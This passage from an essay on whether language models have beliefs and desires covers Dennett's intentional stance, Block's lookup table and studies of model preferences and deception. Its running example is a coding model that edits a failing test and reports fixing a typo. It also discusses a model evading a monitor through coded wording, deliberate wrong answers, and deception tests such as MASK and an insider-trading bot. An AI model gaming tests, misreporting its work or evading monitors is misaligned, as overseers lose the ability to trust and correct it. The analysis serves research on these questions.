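- **Interventions with specific effects.** They suppress the direction while the model summarises a scathing review. If the summary loses its negative verdict but still describes the right film in fluent English, the direction isn't merely a by-product of the model's processing. If the summary turns into nonsense, they have learned much less.
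- **Rival labels.** They list other labels that would have passed the earlier checks, such as "negative words" or "sarcasm", and look for texts on which these disagree. This can eliminate only rivals that somebody has thought of.

Automatic scoring is often a weak test of whether a description is precise. EleutherAI, a research group that develops scoring tools, notes that part of the problem is choosing counterexamples at random. The descriptions "animal" and "dog" both rule out a passage about tax law, so that passage can't show which is more precise. EleutherAI therefore also takes counterexamples from latents with similar directions, which should be harder to tell apart. The scores also need checking. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin examined a standard set of scores for autoencoders and found that two failed several checks and the others were noisier than researchers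 had assumed.

It also helps if the person or system that proposes an explanation doesn't judge it. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* describes such a procedure for behavioural explanations. An investigating model runs 5 to 15 experiments to look for the cause of an unexpected behaviour. Each experiment edits the prompt and measures how much the behaviour changes. A separate judge then scores how well the experiments support the explanation.

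Researchers usually trust interventions more than they should. Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether researchers could use latents to make targeted changes to a model's output. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72. A targeted effect therefore shows that the changed part of the model's activity influences something specific in the output, but not that the model itself divides its activity the way the autoencoder does.

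A label that passed all four checks would be far more than a theme read into noise, but it could still be a rough translation of what the direction tracks. "Unfavourable verdict" and "words that make readers expect an unfavourable verdict" will fit nearly all the same reviews, and perhaps nobody can write a text that fits only one of them. Choosing between them would then depend on a theory of content. A teleosemantic theorist would ask which of the two explains why training preserved the direction, but someone who ties content to present use might find no difference between them.

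## When is it justified to explain a model by beliefs and desires?

We can say that the invoice model edited the test because it wanted a pass without having labelled any of its features. People explain one another's behaviour this way without examining anyone's brain, and they are often right. Dennett built a theory of belief on this practice. He held that we are justified in explaining a system by beliefs and desires when this predicts its behaviour well and no simpler explanation does. Some critics doubt that good prediction is enough for belief, and others think it is irrelevant.

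### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Suppose a player leaves a rook where a chess computer's bishop can capture it without being recaptured. Dennett distinguished three strategies, or stances, for predicting what the computer will do next.

From the **physical stance**, the player works out the move from the computer's physical state and the laws of physics. This means tracing billions of tiny electrical changes, so nobody does it for a chess move. But it is the right stance for predicting what the computer will do after someone spills coffee on it.

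From the **design stance**, the player assumes that the computer will work as its makers intended. With a copy of the program, the player could run the same search by hand, score each position as the program does, and predict that the computer will choose the highest-scoring move. The player can ignore the electronics, but the prediction may be wrong if a chip is faulty.

From the **intentional stance**, the player treats the computer as a rational agent that wants to win and has information about the rules and the board. The player predicts that the computer will take the rook because it believes it can do so safely. This prediction takes a second, but the intentional stance is the riskiest of the three, because a program can work exactly as intended and still play badly.

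In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) breaks the intentional stance into two steps. We first ascribe the beliefs and desires that the system *ought* to have, given what it can perceive, what it needs and what has happened to it. Then we predict that it will act rationally on them. A dehydrated animal that can see a pool ought to want a drink and to believe that the pool contains water, so we expect it to walk there, unless it also believes that a lion is waiting. These steps don't let us predict its speed or exact route.

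Assuming that the system is rational is like assuming good design in artefact hermeneutics. The beliefs can also be tacit. In one of Dennett's examples, a programmer complained that a rival chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early", although no line of its code expressed that belief.

### Are the beliefs really there?

Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of what it means to ask whether someone has a certain belief. On the first, it is like asking whether they have a virus, which is an internal matter of fact that an outside observer can only make an educated guess about. On the second, it is like asking whether they have style or talent. A pianist's talent lies in what she plays and could play, not in something further hidden behind it.

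Dennett called the second view *interpretationism*. The interpretation has to fit the system's behaviour as a whole, including what it would do in other circumstances, but nobody has to actually make the interpretation. Frankish calls theories of this kind *shallow* because they treat a belief as a disposition of the whole system, like conscientiousness, whereas *deep* theories treat it as an internal state that represents something and helps to cause behaviour.

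Dennett thought each view was partly right. He held that beliefs are perfectly objective, but that only someone who adopts the intentional stance can see them. To illustrate this, he imagined Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. A woman answers the phone, learns that her husband is bringing his boss home for dinner within the hour, and asks him to buy some wine. An Earthling who overhears this predicts that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one with a bottle. A Martian can reach the same prediction by tracing the particles, but the Earthling's success looks like a miracle to it.

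The Martian is missing a real pattern. If one road had been closed, or one shop had sold out of wine, the particles would have moved quite differently, but the bottle would still have arrived. In the version of the essay in his book *The intentional stance*, Dennett writes that such patterns impose themselves "not quite inexorably but with great vigor".

Dennett wrote that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer", so it is a mistake to read him as saying that beliefs are useful fictions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes the stance instead as a practical strategy that implies nothing about the real nature of the system, and many people do use it that way.

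In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every data point, whether or not anybody has found that description. In his example, a program prints 900 dots in alternating blocks of black and white, and noise then changes some of them. If only 1% are wrong, anyone can see the blocks, and the shortest way to send the picture is to describe the blocks and list the wrong dots. With enough noise, the blocks disappear and the sender has to send every dot individually.

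Daniel Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A chair tips over when its centre of gravity is no longer above its legs, even though nobody could find that centre by sawing the chair open. He contrasted this with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he had ever lost, which is just as well defined but explains nothing.

Dennett also accepted a consequence that many realists reject, which is that the choice between two interpretations of a person might be indeterminate. Two interpreters might ascribe different beliefs to the same person and do about equally well. Similarly, two people can describe the same noisy pattern differently, one with a simple description and many exceptions, the other with a complicated description and few.

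The computer scientist John McCarthy gave a reason not to find this alarming in his *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979). He argued that concepts such as belief are meaningful only within approximate theories, and that insisting on a definition that covers every conceivable situation destroys a concept that works well in ordinary ones. That seems right, but we still need to know how good the approximation has to be.

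### What the stance has to beat

Suppose a coding model chooses 1,000 times which of two files to open first. A bare list of its choices takes 1,000 bits, one for each choice.

Someone now proposes that the model wants to find the bug and believes that recently edited files are more likely to contain it. Suppose it takes 50 bits to write this down, and that it gives the right file 90% of the time. To recover the full list, a reader also needs to know which predictions to reverse. If $e$ is the share of wrong predictions, the total cost in bits is about

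$$\text{length of the description} + 1000 \times \big[-e \log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)\big]$$

With $e = 0.1$, the exceptions take about 469 bits and the total is 519. This is far below 1,000, so the belief and the desire pick out a real pattern in Dennett's sense.

But suppose that the rule "choose the first option" takes only 10 bits to state and is right 85% of the time. Listing its exceptions takes about 610 more, for a total of 620. This is a real pattern too. The intentional description is 481 bits shorter than the bare list, but only 101 bits shorter than the rule with its exceptions. Only the smaller saving counts in favour of the intentional description, because nearly any description of a fairly regular system is shorter than a bare list.

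This result depends on the simple rule's accuracy and on the number of choices. If the rule were right 89% of the time, it would need about 510 bits, fewer than the intentional description, even though it would still make more mistakes. Over only 100 choices, the intentional description takes about 97 bits and the rule about 71, and the two totals don't become equal until about 284 choices. That is one reason to insist, as Dennett did, that a believer's behaviour must be predictable "voluminously" from the intentional stance. A single edited test provides too little behaviour to do much to justify an intentional description.

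The description "It wants to find the bug" takes only 50 bits because the reader already has a general theory of what people who want things tend to do. Writing out that theory would take far more. Leaving it out of the count is fair if the same theory works for thousands of systems, but less fair if it needs a long list of corrections before it fits language models.

The rival explanation can also be more sophisticated than "choose the first option". In *Mentalistic stances towards AI systems*, Larghi and Datteri imagine a smart speaker that plays Bob Dylan's "Visions of Johanna" when its user asks for Rihanna's "Umbrella". The user might say that the speaker believed he wanted Dylan. Or he might suppose that one of its modules went wrong, such as the one that turns sound into text or the one that searches for the song. Larghi and Datteri count this as a different way of ascribing a mind,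 because the modules process representations. Whatever we call it, the second explanation is better here, because the user would know to check the text the speaker produced from his request, while "it believed I wanted Dylan" gives him no idea what to check.

Beliefs and desires can also differ in how much they help explain a model. The short essay *Making the "stance" explicit* reports that it helps a lot to treat a base model, meaning a language model that has had only pretraining, as having beliefs, but that attributing goals to it helps little. Saying that it "wants" to minimise its prediction error adds nothing to the design stance. On the bit calculation, we should then explain the model by beliefs alone.

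### Thermostats and lookup tables

A common objection to the intentional stance is that it makes belief trivial. We can say that a thermostat turns on the boiler because it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder. Dennett pointed out that we could even say a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and strongly desires to stay there.

Ascribing a belief and a desire to the lectern doesn't help us predict anything, because we already knew it would stay where it was. The thermostat is a harder case, because ascribing a belief and a desire to it does let us predict what it does. But "it turns the boiler on below 20 degrees" gives the same predictions and is no longer. Frankish also describes Dennett's rule of parsimony, that we shouldn't ascribe more specific content than the predictions require. A thermostat can't distinguish rooms from fish tanks, or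 boilers from anything else someone connects to it. At most, it believes that some unspecified thing has too much or too little of some unspecified property.

Dennett was willing to say that a thermostat has beliefs, and thought there is no sharp line between thermostats and people. Critics who find this absurd want to know where "real" belief begins. The lack of a sharp line seems no worse here than between a hill and a mountain, as long as the two ends differ greatly, and they do. One simple rule predicts what a thermostat will do as well as attributing beliefs to it does, but nobody has such a rule for a person or a good chess program.

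Ned Block's objection from 1981 is more serious. He imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation for up to an hour. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of that length. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It talks as sensibly as its programmers, and we can use the intentional stance to predict it as well as we can predict them. But Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because all it does is look up stored lines.

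Nobody could build a lookup table that covers every sensible conversation. If a conversation has 100 turns and each has only ten sensible continuations, the table needs $10^{100}$ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is an adequate defence of the intentional stance as a practical test, because anything that passes in our world must be doing something cleverer than looking up whole conversations. It doesn't rescue interpretationism as an account of what belief *is*, because a coherent imaginary counterexample is enough to refute such an account.

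An interpretationist can accept that Block's machine has beliefs, or can add a condition about how a system produces its behaviour. The first option is difficult, because the obvious explanation of the machine's sensible answers is that its programmers understood the questions. The second means that behaviour alone no longer settles whether a system has beliefs. Block's case is a good reason to add a condition of this kind, but it gives little reason to think that trained models are lookup tables, since a model with a trillion weights can't store $10^{100}$ conversations. Such a model can still store small tables, like the memorised link from Dallas to Austin, and a few correct answers won't show whether they came from one.

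### Machines that talk

People see minds easily. In an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, viewers watched a short film of triangles and a circle moving and described it as a story of pursuit, conflict and escape. In the 1960s, users of Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA, which mostly turned their own statements back into questions, thought it understood them. Freire and colleagues call the corresponding risk with language models *linguistic pareidolia*, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. A model that produces fluent, emotional, first-person text gives a strong impression of a mind, whether or not there is good evidence for one.

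The intentional stance is justified when it predicts what a system will do, so it isn't refuted by how naturally people attribute beliefs to moving triangles or to ELIZA. We can test its predictions in both cases. Someone who has followed the story of the triangles can stop the film and write down what each shape will do next. Someone who thinks that ELIZA understands can ask it to sum up the conversation so far, and the rule "it turns statements into questions" will predict the reply better than any belief we attribute to it.

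This answers the objection only for people who check. Anyone who adjusts the explanation after every surprise will always find a belief that fits, but only by leaving out of the calculation the bits that each adjustment adds to the description.

Cappelen and Dever think the comparison with ELIZA favours language models because, as Freire and colleagues report their argument, the impression of talking to an agent soon disappears with ELIZA but survives long conversations with a modern model. Freire and colleagues reply that models' accuracy can decline in long conversations, and that even perfect consistency wouldn't show that the impression was correct, since better performance might just strengthen the illusion. The second point is right about impressions but less convincing about a record of correct predictions, because it would be strange for an illusion to keep yielding better predictions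 than every rival.

### Does it like tea or choose badly?

Even when the intentional stance works much better than the alternatives for some system, it may be unclear *which* beliefs and desires to ascribe. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a result about this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018).

They divide an explanation of behaviour into two parts. A *reward function* $R$ states how much the agent values each outcome, and a *planner* $p$ turns any reward function into choices. Take an agent that always chooses tea over coffee. Perhaps it values tea more and picks whatever it values most. Or perhaps it hates tea and picks whatever it values least:

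$$p_{\text{best}}(R) = p_{\text{worst}}(-R)$$

The option with the highest value under $R$ has the lowest value under $-R$, so the two explanations predict the same choice every time. A third explanation is that the agent has no preferences, only a fixed habit of choosing tea. Observing more choices won't distinguish these explanations, and neither will asking the agent, because its answer is also behaviour. If it says that it loves tea, the second explanation still fits if the agent is just as bad at choosing its words.

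Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out silly ones. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour are enough to reconstruct it, so together they can't be much shorter than its shortest description. But some silly explanations come very close to that limit. For example, we can say that the agent values doing exactly what it does and always does what it values most, which adds only a few words to a description of the behaviour. It takes only a few more to say the reverse, that the agent values its actual behaviour least and always does what it values least.

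The explanation we would consider correct is often longer. To describe a person who wants to save money but keeps buying things on impulse, we have to say both what they want and how their choices depart from it. Together these imply what the person would do without the impulses, which is more information than their behaviour contains.

The bit calculation can show that a system is worth describing as an agent, but not which such description to choose. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that this choice requires further assumptions about what agents want or how they go wrong, which we can't get from observing behaviour.

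Dennett's version of the intentional stance already includes such an assumption, since anyone who adopts it ascribes the desires the system ought to have and expects it to choose rationally. This rules out the agent that hates tea and always picks it. For complete reversals like this one, an interpretationist can also argue convincingly that we aren't missing a fact, because a state that always leads an agent towards tea wouldn't be a hatred of tea.

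The assumption of rationality helps much less with partial irrationality, which is the usual kind. Suppose a model condemns editing tests whenever anyone asks, but edits them in 40% of runs after repeated failures. It may want the tests to pass and say what its developers like to hear, or it may want to work honestly but choose badly when it keeps failing. Neither explanation makes the model perfectly rational or hopelessly irrational, so the assumption doesn't clearly favour either. The choice matters because a developer might respond to the first by changing what training rewards and to the second by letting the model stop and ask for help.

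### Do language models have beliefs and desires?

Philosophers who discuss language models mostly agree that it is convenient to say what a model "thinks". Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, compares this with saying that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed. Such remarks about a watch are harmless because nobody then treats it as if it could try harder, whereas people do ask language models to try harder.

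Shanahan distinguished the network from the system built around it. The bare network only estimates which words are likely to come next. It may continue "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with "Burundi", but knowing that this word is likely to follow is not the same as knowing a fact about Africa. The network also continues "Twinkle, twinkle" with "little", which doesn't state a fact at all. A chatbot is at least a candidate for having beliefs, because it does something, but Shanahan thought that simple chatbots lacked beliefs in the full sense because they couldn't check what they said against the world.

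Many readers took this to mean that a language model is *just* a word predictor and so can't believe anything. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan rejects that reading. He says he was discussing when it is appropriate to use the word "belief", and had no theory of what belief really is. The word is normally used in situations where someone is asked whether a pot is full of water, goes over to look, and changes their answer. Using it for AI systems becomes more appropriate as they come closer to doing this, first by taking in images, then by running code or fetching web pages, and finally by controlling a robot.

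The invoice model meets this standard much better than the chatbots of 2022 did, because it ran the test, found that the test failed, and changed what it did next. Shanahan's caution still applies to the bare network, but it is now a weaker reason to avoid saying that a coding model has beliefs about the files it has just opened.

Frankish is more willing to ascribe beliefs to a model and much less willing to ascribe desires. When he asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac had married, the answer was Berdychiv, in Ukraine. Its later answers fit this: Balzac wasn't in Rome on his wedding day, his bride was in Berdychiv too, and an admirer called Sally who wanted to see where he married should go there. Frankish thinks we could have predicted the gist of these answers only by ascribing to the model the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv. He admits that in another trial the answer was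 Paris. This is a difficulty for his view, because a belief that changes when someone restarts the conversation predicts much less than one that stays the same.

Frankish argues that a language model has no needs, so it has no reason to want to inform or comfort anybody. The only desire he ascribes to it is to play what he calls the chat game, in which the player produces replies that would be cooperative by the standards of human conversation. On this view, a model that produces advice is making a move in the game, as a chess computer does when it attacks a king, and isn't advising anyone.

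This is appealingly simple, but the argument from needs doesn't fit well with the rest of Frankish's view. A chess computer has no needs either, yet he still ascribes to it a desire to play chess, because doing so helps to predict its behavior. If prediction justifies ascribing that desire, it could justify ascribing others. Frankish says that we ascribe more desires to people because their talk is connected to everything else they do, but coding models now do more than talk too. A model might change a test so that it passes, then report that it fixed a typo. A desire to pass the test would lead us to expect this, but a desire to give cooperative and truthful replies would not.

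van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, a group mostly at Leiden, defend a pragmatist position. They argue that we never observe "real" understanding in anyone, including other people. We say that a man running towards a bus stop wants to catch the bus because this makes sense of what he is doing and helps us to predict that he will wave at the driver. If the same way of talking helps us to deal with a language model, we need no other justification. Scientists may have good reason to avoid it, since they also want their theories to be simple, to have a wide scope and to fit with what other fields have found.

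The distinction between everyday and scientific purposes is helpful, but van Dijk and colleagues count more things as useful than Dennett did. They note that a chatbot imitating a friend or a dead relative could give someone a sense of relationship or consolation. The chatbot might console that person just as well if "she remembers me" predicted nothing about its replies. Van Dijk and colleagues conclude that the value to us of ascribing mental states to a system justifies doing so, whether or not the system actually has them. For Dennett, an ascription had to pick out a pattern that would be there even if nobody found it useful or comforting, and this is the better standard for anyone who needs to know what a model will do.

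In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Cappelen and Dever go furthest in the other direction, arguing that advanced language models are full cognitive agents with beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT answered a question, rather than from a theory of mind or the details of the network. They infer that something that answers questions knows things, that something that knows things has beliefs, and that something that acts has intentions. They treat failures such as invented references as mistakes of the kind that agents make.

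The weak point of this argument is its first step. Frankish would say that the model made a move in the chat game without answering anybody, and the transcript fits that description as well as it fits the claim that the model answered someone. Cappelen and Dever can reply that theirs is the ordinary description and that the burden of proof is on those who reject it. That is reasonable for a chat about Balzac, but ordinary descriptions are not always literal, as when we say that a cash machine refused to give us money.

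Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, rejects this approach as a category mistake. Fenoglio argues that being an agent in conversation means occupying a position in a human practice, where others can challenge what one says, demand reasons and hold one responsible. On this view, no behaviour can show that a model occupies such a position, however capable the model becomes, although Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give one to an artificial system. This is plausible for promising and testifying, but much less so for belief. A baby who looks for a toy behind a cushion believes that it is there, even though nobody asks the baby for reasons.

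List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, keeps Dennett's test but treats passing it only as evidence of agency. If we can't explain a system well without treating it as an agent, List takes this as evidence that it is one, just as the success of physics is evidence that gravity exists. Passing the test doesn't make the system an agent, just as a driving licence doesn't make someone able to drive. List can therefore say that the evidence for agency in Block's machine is excellent but misleading, which interpretationists find hard to say.

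The drawback is that List needs an account of agency that doesn't depend on the explanation's success. He defines beliefs as representations of how things are and desires as representations of a goal or rankings of possible outcomes, so evidence about a model's internal states is relevant. We also have to ask for whom the intentional explanation is indispensable. If we need it only because nobody has yet thought of a simpler rule, its success is stronger evidence about the limits of our knowledge than about the model.

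List's paper also contains a more demanding condition, which he uses to define control over one's actions. A mental state makes the difference to an action if the agent wouldn't have done it without that state, and would still have done it with that state in similar circumstances. To test this on the invoice model, a developer could tell it that a failing test is acceptable as long as it reports the failure, and separately change the invoice, the programming language and the wording of the request. If the edits stop in the first case and continue in the others, "it wanted the test to pass" does more than summarise the model's past behaviour.

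## Does describing a model as an agent predict what it does?

Someone who doubts that the invoice model wants anything can still learn from counting how often it edits tests under different conditions. Ascribing beliefs and desires to the model is worthwhile only if doing so also predicts what it will do in situations nobody has tried yet.

### What experiments explain without a mind

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Each question had four options, such as a scale from "very important" to "not at all important". They varied only the order of the options and whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. Neither change affects what a question means, but every model changed some of its answers.

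They converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, so neighbouring answers are 0.33 apart. The standard deviation between countries is 0.114, about a third of a step. Changing the format often shifted a model's answers by more than this standard deviation. A model that always replied "2" would produce similar shifts, because 2 means "rather important" when the list starts with "very important" but "not very important" when the list is reversed. The model would therefore seem to move a whole step.

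In another experiment, models compared versions of the same cover letter written in contrasting cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist. Their preferences again varied with how the researchers asked.

The experiments establish that the format affects the answers, and anyone who designs a survey for models can use that finding without taking a view about the model's mind. They also show that when a small change to the survey changes the result, this can count against a mental explanation of the result. Someone who had used only one version of the survey might have concluded that a model shares the values of people in Japan, when reversing the answers would have moved it closer to another country.

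The comparison with people is less convincing because the figure of 0.114 measures how much countries differ, not how much people's answers change when someone reverses the options. To learn whether models are less consistent than people, researchers would have to give people the same survey in both formats.

Poor results also don't always show that a model lacks an ability. A model might answer consistently in words but not when it can reply only with a number, so a test that allowed only numbers would miss that consistency.

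Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a case where it is hard to tell whether a model was unable to deceive or wasn't trying to. A user asks a multiple-choice question, claims that a correct answer will help to build a weapon, and demands a single letter. Google's model Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. It may have meant the wrong letter as a clumsy refusal, with no intention of deceiving anyone, or it may have been trying to deceive the user but couldn't suppress its habit of adding an explanation. Even if a larger model gave the wrong letter without explaining itself, that wouldn't settle what Gemma was trying to do.

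### Do a model's choices fit a ranking?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the case for stable preferences in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". For most experiments, the researchers asked each question ten times and put the two outcomes in both orders.

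They then tried to summarise each model's choices with a *utility function*, which gives every outcome a number, so that the model prefers outcomes with higher numbers. Because models don't always choose the same way, each outcome gets an average utility $m$ and a variance $v$, which measures how much its utility fluctuates. To predict a choice between outcomes 1 and 2, the researchers compare the gap between the averages with the size of the fluctuations:

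$$z = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{v_1 + v_2}}$$

The chance that the model prefers outcome 1 is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, each with a variance of 1. The model should then choose the first over the second 76% of the time, and the second over the third equally often. The formula also predicts that it will choose the first over the third 92% of the time, even if nobody has asked about that pair.

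The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and the utility function has to fit them all with only 1,000 numbers. Mazeika and colleagues found that it predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices.

They also looked for cycles, such as preferring a parrot to a kayak, a kayak to a horse, and a horse to a parrot. If a model chose at random, a quarter of trios would form a cycle, because two of the eight possible combinations of choices are cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of trios did.

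The choices of large models fit a ranking, but so would those of a program that always chose whichever outcome came first in the alphabet. Its choices would have no cycles, and a utility function could predict them perfectly. A more serious alternative explanation is that the model picks whatever people usually write about more favourably, which would also put the kayak above the asteroid.

To justify saying that a model has preferences, the ranking should also predict another kind of behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues therefore asked open questions, such as which painting from a certain museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. This shows that the ranking is not just a product of the A-or-B format. It is weaker evidence that the ranking guides what a model does, because both kinds of question ask about imaginary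 situations. A model could also answer both by naming the painting that people praise most.

### Indifference, or a habit of answering "A"?

When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. In both orders, it chose the money when the sum was raised to $10,000 and the car when it was lowered to $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the constant "A" as indifference, which a model expresses by always picking the same letter when it has to answer. They found that averaging over both orders, which turns "always A" into a 50–50 choice, made the utility functions fit much better.

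The changes in the sum are good evidence that the model's choices depend on the options as well as the letters. But the same answers could come from a slight preference for the car and a stronger habit of answering "A". Averaging over the two orders cancels the habit in either case, so the better fit isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

Another test is to let the model say that it has no preference. Khan and colleagues did this in a case study and report that high-level findings from *Utility Engineering* did not replicate. This suggests that the forced choice created some of the preferences it seemed to reveal. But the model may also have preferences and still answer that it has none, because developers may have trained it to avoid taking sides. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny valuing people from one country more than those from another even when its choices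 imply that it does.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Mazeika and colleagues checked whether rankings survive changes in language, spelling, wording and option labels, as well as a long stretch of unrelated programming text. For GPT-4o and its smaller version, the rankings remained highly correlated. But correlation is unaffected by a shift that changes every rating equally. If three ratings change from 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the old and new ratings correlate perfectly, although each has moved by more than the typical difference between countries. A model can therefore keep its ranking while its ratings change. A ranking is also more easily kept stable when it includes both kayaks and asteroids than when all the outcomes are nearly equally good.

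This matters for the most striking result in *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers computed such rates by fitting a curve for each country,

$$U(N) = a \ln N + b$$

where $N$ is the number of lives and $a$ and $b$ are constants. If two countries have the same $a$, the exchange rate between them is $e^{\Delta b / a}$, where $\Delta b$ is the difference between their values of $b$. A rate of ten requires a difference of about $2.3a$. If a change of format halved that difference, the rate would drop to about three, even though the model still ranked the countries the same way. So it is much safer to say that GPT-4o's choices favoured one country than to say by how much.

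Both studies appeared in early 2025 and tested models that are now old. Mazeika and colleagues found that order effects became rarer as models got larger, which is some reason to expect the models of 2026 to choose more consistently. But that is an extrapolation, so a developer who needs to know about a current model should repeat both kinds of test on it.

### Is the model lying or playing a part?

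Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted examples of strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They share Dennett's view of belief but argue that beliefs and intentions are harder to ascribe to language models than to people or animals.

Attributing intentions takes some care even with animals. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden, may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests a habit. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

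In a harder case, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to summarise the other applicants in more critical language. This could be a plan to fool the monitor or just a learned way of describing certain people. Smith and colleagues expect the second, because the training was narrow, but think further experiments are needed to find out. One could tell the model that nobody is monitoring it and see whether it starts to mention nationality.

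Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing any two helps us work out the third. We usually have a good idea of what an animal wants. If a hungry dog goes straight to a closed cupboard, we can infer that it believes there is food inside. But we are often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its desires, and its actions fit many combinations of the two.

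Some artificial agents are built with explicit beliefs and preferences. *Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated agent that looks for cheese in a T-shaped maze and can first check a cue. Its designers put its beliefs about the maze and its preferences for what it will observe in separate parts of the program, and wrote the rule that combines them. If the agent does something odd, they can look up which part was responsible. Nobody built such parts into a language model, so researchers have to infer its beliefs and preferences.

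Researchers usually test what an agent believes by varying its situation, but with a language model, the description of a situation can change what it seems to believe. In a test called MASK, the instructions tell a model that it is an agent guarding secret documents, and that nobody else knows about a recent incident. The President then asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, but it also described its own rigid posture and unwavering gaze, as a novelist would. The test would count this as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in the situation.

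Smith and colleagues asked several Google models how plausible it was that they would see such instructions in real use. Most of the models rated them much less plausible than instructions from actual users. When asked to guess who had written the MASK instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues admit that the question may have prompted the suspicion, but the novelistic details appeared before anyone had asked it.

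Smith and colleagues used a different instruction to tell Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another developer. Gemini then called itself Qwen, and they had great difficulty making it stop. By contrast, when they told Gemini in its MASK roles that it could stop roleplaying and asked about its identity, it nearly always said it was Gemini. They conclude that the Qwen instruction may have changed Gemini's belief about what it was, in which case it wasn't lying.

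They also consider whether Gemini was just obeying its instructions, but reject this partly because "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same lasting effect. That is weak evidence, because an obedient model would also stop pretending when told to stop. The secret agent is a better comparison, since those instructions also state the role as a fact. The difference between the two cases fits the idea that Gemini accepts a plausible claim about itself and plays along with an implausible one.

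A person who believes one thing and says another often reveals the belief by acting on it. A chatbot that only talks provides little evidence of this kind. If it contradicts itself, researchers have two statements but no action to show which one it believes. Smith and colleagues therefore suggest studying agents that can use tools, though they warn that real behaviour is often harder to explain than behaviour in a constructed test. For example, the invoice model's behaviour when its test file is locked would be better evidence of what it believes than its answer to another question.

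Some uncertainty about content would remain even then. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who has left a keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether this person believes that it is in the bedroom, on the bed or on some flat surface. This indeterminacy is harmless, because all these beliefs would send the person home to look for it. But whether a model is lying or playing a part does matter, because a model that is only playing a part may behave quite differently when the situation is real.

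### The network, the character or the conversation?

Mazeika and colleagues also told a model that it was Joe Biden or another American politician before asking what it preferred. The simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had almost the same utilities, with a correlation of 0.98, while the correlation between Sanders and Donald Trump was only 0.13. If a coherent ranking were enough for having preferences, the model would have the preferences of both Sanders and Trump. It is more natural to ascribe each set of preferences to a character and to say that the model can produce many characters.

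Developers train most chat models to play one character by default, the helpful assistant. People usually mean this character when they say what a model wants, which is reasonable as long as the character behaves similarly across conversations. But the Qwen experiment suggests that a single sentence can change even what the default character seems to believe about itself.

Other beliefs belong to a single conversation. If the invoice model believes that the test contains a typo, that belief comes from the files it has opened and the failures it has seen. Another copy of the same model, working for someone else at the same time, has no beliefs about the invoice.

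It can also be useful to attribute beliefs to something behind the character, as we do with actors. An actor playing a dying king will get up and leave if the fire alarm rings, and we can't predict this from what the king believes. Similarly, Gemini dropped the role of secret agent as soon as someone told it to stop. We could have predicted this by assuming that the assistant believed the scene was fictional, but not from the secret agent's beliefs.

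This distinction also matters in a widely used test in which a model plays a trading bot called Alpha. The bot receives inside information, can break company policy by trading on it, and then has to answer its boss's questions about the trade. If the bot lies, the character has deceived its boss, but the assistant has tried to deceive someone only if it believes the boss is real.

So it makes sense to ascribe a belief or desire to the conversation, the character or the network, depending on which changes it survives. A tendency that disappears when the conversation ends belongs to that conversation, and one that lasts until someone assigns another role belongs to the character. Only a tendency that survives a change of both conversation and character would be a good reason to ascribe desires to the network. The rewording experiments in *Utility Engineering* didn't test this, because they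 varied the language and format of the questions but not the character.

### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

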